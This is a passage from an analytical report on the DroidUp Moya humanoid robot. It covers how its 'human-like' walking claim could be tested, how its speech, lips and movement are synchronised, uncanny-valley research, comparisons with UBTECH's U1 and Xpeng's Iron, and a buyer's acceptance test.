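The course should include starts, stops, 90° turns and a few seconds of standing. Feng and colleagues excluded acceleration and deceleration from their analysis, as gait studies often do, but a robot in a lobby will spend much of its time speeding up and slowing down. Moya should complete the course perhaps 20 times on each of three days, and the results should include every fall and aborted attempt. Testing two or three copies of the robot would show whether the first one's results were typical.

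The laboratory should report how much stride length and duration vary, as well as their averages, because people's strides vary slightly and a robot's may be identical.

Viewers would then see the recordings on the same neutral, solid body. Moving dots would hide the robot's appearance even better, but a solid body is the stricter test. In 1998, Jessica Hodgins and colleagues found that viewers noticed differences between motions more easily on a solid figure than on a stick figure. Each viewer would see equal numbers of human and robot clips in random order and answer "person" or "robot", without knowing which company built the robot.

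Forty viewers watching 50 clips each would give 2,000 answers. If those answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. In practice it would be larger, because one viewer's answers tend to resemble each other, so adding viewers would help more than adding clips. Li and colleagues also trained a program to predict the ratings, but its average error was 0.58 points, nearly half the gap between human and robot walking. It could screen early versions of a gait but not replace the viewers.

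A few clips should show people deliberately imitating Moya. In the *Motion Turing Test* data, the ratings of people imitating robots partly overlapped with those of the robots. If viewers in the new test also call the imitators robots, they are probably reacting to stiffness rather than a subtler mechanical fault. Viewers could then rate each clip from rigid to elegant and from choppy to smooth, two scales from the 2024 study of similarity measures. DroidUp could use these ratings to decide what to fix.

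A laboratory could produce a percentage with a clear meaning by blending Moya's gait with a human one and finding the point at which viewers start to notice the robot. *Projecting the New Body* (2025) describes software that blends basic walking patterns in adjustable amounts, so that people learning to use a robotic leg can pick the figure that walks as they think they do. The same method could be applied to Moya. If viewers noticed nothing until the mixture was 60% Moya, then 60% would be the share of Moya's gait at which people begin to see a difference.

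Finally, the laboratory should choose its measures before collecting any data, because otherwise it could calculate several scores and report only the highest. It should then publish the joint angles, the videos of the neutral figure and the code.

### Which results would support the claim

At minimum, a test could confirm that Moya scores 92% on a measure DroidUp had named beforehand. That score would support calling its walk "human-like" only if people's walks scored about the same when compared with one another.

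The claim would have stronger support if Moya's Gait Profile Score fell within the range of 95% of the human group at the same speed, and if viewers could barely tell Moya's walk from a person's. Guessing would give 50% correct answers, so a reasonable limit, set in advance, would be 55%. The whole margin of error would have to fall below that limit, because viewers failing to beat chance in a small study is weak evidence that they can't tell the difference.

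The two kinds of evidence could also conflict. If Moya's knee motion had a correlation of 0.92 with the human average but viewers picked out the robot in nine clips out of ten, DroidUp's figure would be correct and its advertising would be misleading. If viewers mistook the robot for a person but its joint torques were very different from a person's, the claim would hold for appearance, which is what a hotel is paying for. The robot might still waste energy and wear out its knees.

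Moya might also pass the test when walking in a straight line but fail when turning. DroidUp could then claim human-like walking along a corridor, but a receptionist has to turn towards each new guest.

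## Making face, voice and movement agree

If a guest at a reception desk asks Moya where the lift is, the robot should glance towards the lift, speak, shape its lips to the words, raise an arm and stay balanced while the arm moves. Even if each part works well on its own, the answer can still look wrong, for instance if a smile appears half a second after a cheerful sentence ends.

### One clock for the whole body

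The speech and movements in a reply shouldn't all start together. People usually look at an object about a second before they name it, so Moya should look at the lift well before saying "lift". The lips have to close before the "p" in "upstairs". The balance software also needs the planned arm movement in advance, because swinging a 1.5 kg arm forward by 0.3 m moves the centre of mass of a 32 kg robot by about 1.4 cm.

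The usual solution is to schedule every action on a shared clock and send each command early enough for the action to happen on time. Suppose the loudspeaker plays a sound 40 ms after receiving it, the lip motors need 80 ms to reach a position, and the neck needs 200 ms to nod. If the software sends all three commands at once, the lips trail the voice by 40 ms and the nod trails it by 160 ms. To align them, the software must send the neck command 200 ms before the word is due, the lip command 80 ms before and the sound 40 ms before. It therefore needs the word 200 ms ahead, which delays the reply unless the designer lets the first nod come late.

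Lip movements need the tightest timing. According to 1998 television guidance from the International Telecommunication Union, viewers notice a mismatch when the sound is about 45 ms early or 125 ms late. They therefore notice lips that lag behind the voice more easily than lips that lead it, so a designer who is unsure of a motor's delay should send the lip command slightly early.

UBTECH claims that its U1 robot keeps speech and lips within 20 ms of each other. Nobody would notice an error that small, and ordinary video at 30 frames per second couldn't confirm the figure. It is unclear whether the figure includes the time the motors and skin take to move. DroidUp has published no equivalent figure for Moya.

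Speech and mouth movements can also drift apart because sound hardware and motor controllers often have separate clocks. If the clocks' rates differ by 50 parts per million, they will be 180 ms apart after an hour. Software can avoid this by realigning them at the start of every sentence, but a robot playing a long recorded speech without this correction could slowly lose its lip-sync.

### How long an answer can take

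People answer each other quickly. In 2009, Tanya Stivers and colleagues measured the gap between yes-or-no questions and their answers in ten languages, not including Mandarin. The gap averaged about 200 ms, ranging from almost nothing in Japanese to nearly half a second in Danish. Preparing even a single word takes about 600 ms, so people must start planning their answer before the question ends.

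People allow robots more time to respond. When Toshiyuki Shiwa and colleagues varied a robot's response time in 2008, people liked a one-second delay best, and their ratings fell once the delay passed two seconds. A filler word, the Japanese equivalent of "well...", softened the effect of longer delays.

The budget below compares a simple design, where each program waits for the previous one to finish, with one where they overlap. The figures are plausible assumptions, not measurements of Moya.

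| Stage | Simple design | Overlapping design |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that the visitor has finished | 700 ms | 200 ms |
| Completing the transcript | 200 ms | 50 ms |
| Sending data to a server and back | 100 ms | None, if the model runs on the robot |
| Composing the first few words | 500 ms | 200 ms |
| Generating the first sound | 250 ms | 100 ms |
| Preparing the face and body | 100 ms | 50 ms |
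| Total | 1,850 ms | 600 ms |

The simple design only just stays under two seconds, and a slow network would push it over. The overlapping design is slower than a person but well within what people accept from a robot. Speech software had reached this range by 2024, when OpenAI gave an average response time of 320 ms for GPT-4o, a model that takes in and produces speech directly, compared with at least 2.8 seconds for its earlier chain of separate programs. A robot with a face has to hold the sound back a little longer so that its lips can move into position.

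Deciding that the visitor has finished speaking takes the largest share of the simple design's response time, and faster computers don't help much. People often pause for longer than 200 ms mid-sentence, so a robot that treats every such pause as the end will interrupt them, but one that always waits 700 ms will seem slow. A better system also uses the words and the pitch of the voice, so it keeps waiting after "I'm looking for the..." but answers "Where's the lift?" promptly.

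Moya could also glance aside during the pause before it answers. People tend to look away as they begin a long answer, and experiments with robots suggest that a brief glance aside makes a pause look thoughtful. But a robot that glances aside before telling someone the time will look odd, so the software has to estimate how long its answer will take.

### DroidSoul

The only known account of DroidSoul is in a promotional article by ITBear. The software supposedly combines Moya's senses to move it from "understanding" to "resonance". Moya reportedly watches people as they approach, tilts its head to listen, and speaks more slowly when someone hesitates. DroidUp's definition of a fully biomimetic robot also requires it to start interactions itself.

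A robot can combine its senses to work out which of two people at a desk is speaking. A microphone array can estimate where the voice is coming from, and a camera can check whose lips are moving. Touch helps when someone taps the robot's shoulder from outside the camera's view. The software could greet anyone who comes within 2 m and faces the robot for a second. If a visitor hesitates, with long pauses and repeated "ums", Moya could respond by speaking more slowly and waiting longer before replying, which would be valuable in elderly care. None of this requires resonance, and a visitor couldn't easily tell a few good rules from a sophisticated model.

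DroidUp has not disclosed which speech and language models Moya uses, whether they run inside the robot or on a server, or what Moya does when its network connection fails. It also has not disclosed how much of its demonstrations is scripted or remotely operated. eWeek credits Moya with "nuanced, extended conversations" but cites only promotional videos. A quick, relevant answer wouldn't rule out a remote operator, because a person listening over a good connection can also reply within a second.

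UBTECH has disclosed somewhat more about the U1. Chang (2026), in *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China*, reports that its emotional AI model runs locally on the RK3588, a Rockchip chip, and that user data stays on the device. In its press release, UBTECH also promises deep reasoning by models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Even 100 billion parameters would take up about 50 GB at half a byte each, and the RK3588 supports at most 32 GB of memory. The fast replies may well come from the robot, but the deeper reasoning almost certainly runs on a server. A buyer of Moya should ask DroidUp which parts of its AI run on the robot and which on a server, since this affects both privacy and delay.

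Li Qingdu has been more modest than DroidUp's marketing. In the August 2026 interview published by 新浪网, Li said most bionic robots were at the stage of refining gaze and microexpressions. To resemble people in spirit, Li said, they would also have to synchronise body, expression and speech, then learn social tact, empathy suited to the situation, and how to read context. Li expected this to take companion robots a long time.

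ITBear had claimed two months earlier that Moya's face, voice and body already worked together smoothly. But Li's remark is some evidence that DroidUp hasn't solved synchronisation either, because a founder who had solved it would have had good reason to say so. Li did say "most" robots, though, so Moya could be an exception.

### Mori's uncanny valley

The fear that a nearly human robot will repel people goes back to *The Uncanny Valley*, an essay that Masahiro Mori, then an engineering professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, published in Japanese in 1970. Mori argued that affinity doesn't rise steadily with human likeness, the way a car's speed rises as the driver presses the accelerator. People feel more affinity for a toy robot than for an industrial arm, but affinity drops suddenly as a figure becomes almost human and recovers only when the likeness is nearly complete. The English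 name first appeared in a book in 1978, according to Kageki's *An Uncanny Mind*.

Mori's main example was an artificial hand that looks real until someone shakes it and feels a cold, limp grip. Moya's heated skin should remove the coldness. Mori also thought that movement deepened the uncanny valley. He described a robot shown at the 1970 world exposition in Osaka, with 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face, whose smile turned creepy when its designers halved the speed.

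Mori sketched the curve from intuition. He recommended aiming for a moderate likeness instead of trying to cross the valley. Robertson (2020), in *No Place for Robots*, describes the curve as grounds for not building humanlike robots at all.

### Evidence for and against the valley

In 2016 Maya Mathur and David Reichling collected 80 photographs of real robots' faces, from plainly mechanical to almost human, and asked people how much they liked each one. As the faces became more human, average liking rose, fell and rose again, roughly as Mori had drawn it. This is good evidence because the faces belonged to existing robots, whereas many studies blend a doll's face into a person's, which can make the images look strange for unrelated reasons. But photographs leave out voice and movement.

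Other results fit Mori's curve less well. In 2009 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues let people interact with a realistic android and with the man it copied, Hiroshi Ishiguro, and found no significant difference in how much they liked the two. In 2014 Lukasz Piwek and colleagues tested Mori's claim about movement with animated characters. Natural movement made the characters more acceptable, including those that people disliked when they were still. So if movement does cause unease, the likely reason is that it looks unnatural.

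A 2015 review by Jari Kätsyri and colleagues may reconcile these findings. It found little evidence that liking falls at a particular degree of human likeness, but better evidence that mismatched features, such as realistic skin around artificial eyes, cause the unease. If so, a moderately humanlike robot could disturb people more than a very humanlike one whose features match better.

Wade Mitchell and colleagues tested this in 2011 by showing people videos of a robot and a human, each with either a human or a synthetic voice. Viewers found the robot with the human voice and the human with the synthetic voice eerier than the matched pairs. Improving one feature can therefore make the whole robot eerier, which is a concern for DroidUp because it is perfecting skin and eyes before synchronisation.

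Mismatched movement poses a similar problem. In a brain-scanning experiment published in 2012, Ayse Saygin and colleagues showed 20 people films of the android Repliee Q2, the woman it resembled, and the same android with its skin removed. The android with skin, which looked human but moved mechanically, produced the most distinctive response in brain areas involved in understanding other people's actions. Saygin's team suggested that the brain expects human movement from a human body and reacts when that prediction fails. They didn't show that this reaction is the feeling of unease, so the experiment only supports a possible mechanism.

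One part of a face can also fail to match the rest. In 2011 Angela Tinwell and colleagues found that virtual characters seemed more uncanny when their upper faces didn't move with the emotion. If Moya's mouth smiles while its brow and eyelids stay still, a stronger smile may make the robot look more uncanny.

The mismatch explanation seems more convincing than the idea of a fixed valley, and it is more useful to DroidUp because it gives the engineers something to fix. But critics can find some mismatch afterwards in almost any robot people dislike, so researchers need to test the explanation with experiments that change one feature at a time.

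### The reaction to Moya

Moya's realistic face doesn't match its stiff walk, and the face may not keep up with the voice if the voice is as fluent as the promotional videos suggest. New Atlas describes the response as mixed. Some people mentioned the uncanny valley, and others compared Moya to a character from *Westworld* or a walking ghost. SlashGear's *'Biomimetic AI Robot' Debuts In China* calls the robot creepy in its headline.

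These comments can't show how many people dislike Moya, or why. People with strong feelings are more likely to post. Most commenters saw only short clips, none could feel the warm skin, and many had probably read the word "creepy" first. Visitors who meet Moya in a lobby might react better or much worse.

A Fox News columnist's reaction to Moya doesn't quite fit Mori's curve. The columnist found the skin plasticky, the eyes vacant and the movement slightly off, but could tell at first glance that Moya was a robot, and became uncomfortable after learning more about it. Better lip-sync won't help someone who is uneasy about the purpose of a warm robot with cameras behind its eyes.

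DroidUp could separate these causes by asking a few hundred viewers to rate how eerie Moya seems in one recorded conversation. Some would see the original, some a version with the lips delayed by 150 ms, and others only the head, which would hide the walk. Half of each group would first read about the cameras and the heated skin. If delaying the lips raised the ratings much more than the description did, DroidUp should work on timing. If the description mattered more, it should work on privacy and on how it presents the robot.

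### Moya beside U1 and Iron

UBTECH's U1 is the closest product to Moya, and its launch shows that such a robot can fall short of its advertising. In *1.3万人抢着下单的优必选机器人 原来只卖“情绪价值”，连“仿生”都差点意思*, 顾 (2026) describes watching the launch online and finding the robots' speech fluent but their expressions clearly stiff. 雷达财经's *最高99万！优必选机器人卖爆，但实机有落差* (2026) reports that journalists and members of the public who saw the real machines complained that they fell noticeably short of the promotional videos. UBTECH's counterpart to the 92% figure comes from its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, who put the U1's realism at over 90%, with no published method.

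According to Gasgoo's *Starting from 119,800 yuan, UBTECH UWORLD U1 full-channel orders exceed 10,000* (2026), UBTECH's U1 Lite costs 119,800 yuan, the Pro 169,800, and the Ultra 880,000 for the female version or 990,000 for the male. The Lite is only half a body, and the Pro has a full body but can't walk by itself, so the Ultra is a fair comparison for Moya. At a reported 1.2 million yuan, Moya costs about 36% more than the female Ultra.

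The carmaker Xpeng showed the current version of its Iron robot in November 2025. Iron has soft skin over a human-shaped body but a curved display instead of a face, so it can walk like a person without having to reproduce human facial expressions.

| | Moya | U1 | Iron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | About 1.2 million yuan, reported | 119,800 to 990,000 yuan | None announced at launch |
| Mobility | Walks slowly in footage | Lite and Pro don't walk, Ultra does | Walks very naturally, but fell at a public event |
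| Skin | Silicone, 32 to 36 °C claimed | Silicone in three layers, warmth claimed | Soft covering |
| Face | Moving silicone | Moving silicone, more than 30 expressions claimed | Curved display |
| Evidence of delivery | Unnamed customers only | Named business customers | Mass production planned for late 2026 |

Even the U1's published figures conflict. According to 顾, the launch presentation gave 24 degrees of freedom for the face alone, while TMTPost's *交付缩水八成，优必选给具身智能泼了一盆冷水* (2026) gives 19 for the whole head.

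UBTECH has much stronger evidence of delivery, though it is weaker than you might expect from its order numbers. The company announced 13,361 orders at the June launch, but customers could reserve a U1 with a 3,000 yuan deposit that was refundable until mid-July. UBTECH first hoped to deliver all of them by the end of 2026. In August its finance chief lowered the forecast to between 1,500 and 2,000, at most 15% of the orders. According to TMTPost, the first deliveries were on 16 September, to two car dealership groups and a South Korean robot park. None of these buyers is a household, and some of the robots may be for rental or display.

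On 28 September, the customer service desk of UBTECH's online shop told National Business Daily that the U1 was still on pre-sale, but UBTECH replied the same day that deliveries had begun, in order of booking. By mid-November one of the dealership groups, Yongda, had agreed to buy 400 U1 Pros for about 68 million yuan, according to 中财网's *优必选首获消费级大单* (2026). DroidUp has not produced this kind of evidence for Moya, with a named buyer, model, quantity and price. The Yongda deal is still an order, though, and UBTECH had limited capacity to fill it by the end of the year.

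### Would a mechanical face be better?

Many manufacturers avoid the problem by making robots that are obviously machines. SlashGear cites Boston Dynamics' plastic and metal robots and suggests that the uncanny valley may be the reason. A mechanical face also lowers expectations. If a metal robot takes two seconds to answer, visitors may assume it is processing the question, but the same silence from a realistic face looks like a lapse.

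Bai Huiren, a philosopher at Zhejiang University whom Gu interviewed, argues that companionship doesn't require a human appearance, because pets and plants already provide stable emotional support. Bai thinks manufacturers choose human forms largely for commercial reasons and because people find them easy to understand. The furry robot seal PARO supports Bai's argument, since people don't expect it to lip-sync.

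DroidUp has not answered this argument directly. Its closest responses are its statement that Moya breaks away from the "steel image" of humanoids and Li's view that a robot serving people should be warm. Both are good arguments against cold metal, but neither shows that a robot needs a human face. DroidUp could put heated, padded hands on a robot with a simple cartoon face and keep most of the benefit in a handshake.

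The better case for Moya's appearance is in reception work. TMTPost argues that a lifelike robot can reduce the psychological distance from visitors while greeting or guiding them, without becoming involved in their emotional lives. Visitors also already know how to read a human face, whereas they might have to learn that a blue light means "listening". DroidUp could test whether this outweighs the risk of a mismatch by running the same software on Moya and a plainer robot in the same lobby. Until it does, the mechanical design is the safer choice for a buyer who mainly wants visitors to get directions.

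Chinese rules on humanlike AI interaction, in force since 15 July 2026, require providers to remind users that they are dealing with AI and not a person, according to Zhejiang Daily. The rules also forbid services from making emotional dependence a goal. If the rules apply to Moya, DroidUp will have to decide how a robot designed to seem human should keep reminding people that it isn't, particularly when it starts the conversation.

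### An acceptance test for a buyer

A buyer can learn more from testing Moya for one day than from all the published videos. The test should take place in the buyer's own building, with visitors who have never met the robot and no DroidUp staff in the room. One camera with a microphone should record both the visitor and the robot at 240 frames per second, so that the buyer can measure every delay from the same recording.

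| Test | What to do | Reasonable result |
|---|---|---|
| Unscripted conversation | 20 visitors each talk to Moya for five minutes about a topic the buyer draws at random | Half the replies start within one second, and nine in ten within two |
| Interruption | Visitors say "wait" or change the question while Moya is speaking | The voice and lips stop together within half a second, and Moya answers the new question |
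| Two people at once | Two visitors ask different questions from opposite sides | Moya looks at the person it is answering, then turns to the other |
| Hours of running | Moya works a full shift, with charging breaks, and repeats the same ten sentences every hour | Lip-sync and reply times don't get worse, and the buyer logs every restart and helping hand |

Interrupting Moya is a particularly good test because its response is hard to fake with a stored performance. Moya has to detect the visitor's speech while it is talking, which means subtracting its own voice from the microphone signal. If the sound stops but the lips keep moving, the speech and the face are not using the same clock. The test should also include some hesitant questions, since a robot could achieve short reply times by cutting people off.

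The long run matters because short demonstrations don't reveal overheating, drift or flat batteries. Gasgoo reports that the U1 runs for only two to four hours per charge, and Moya's battery life is unknown. How failures are distributed also matters to the buyer. Twenty conversations without a serious failure would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, so a hotel that expects hundreds of guests a day needs a longer trial before paying for the robot.

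To check for a hidden operator, the buyer should ask DroidUp to list every server Moya needs and block all other connections during the test. A person could still be working behind one of the approved servers, so the contract should require DroidUp to disclose any human control and keep logs of it.
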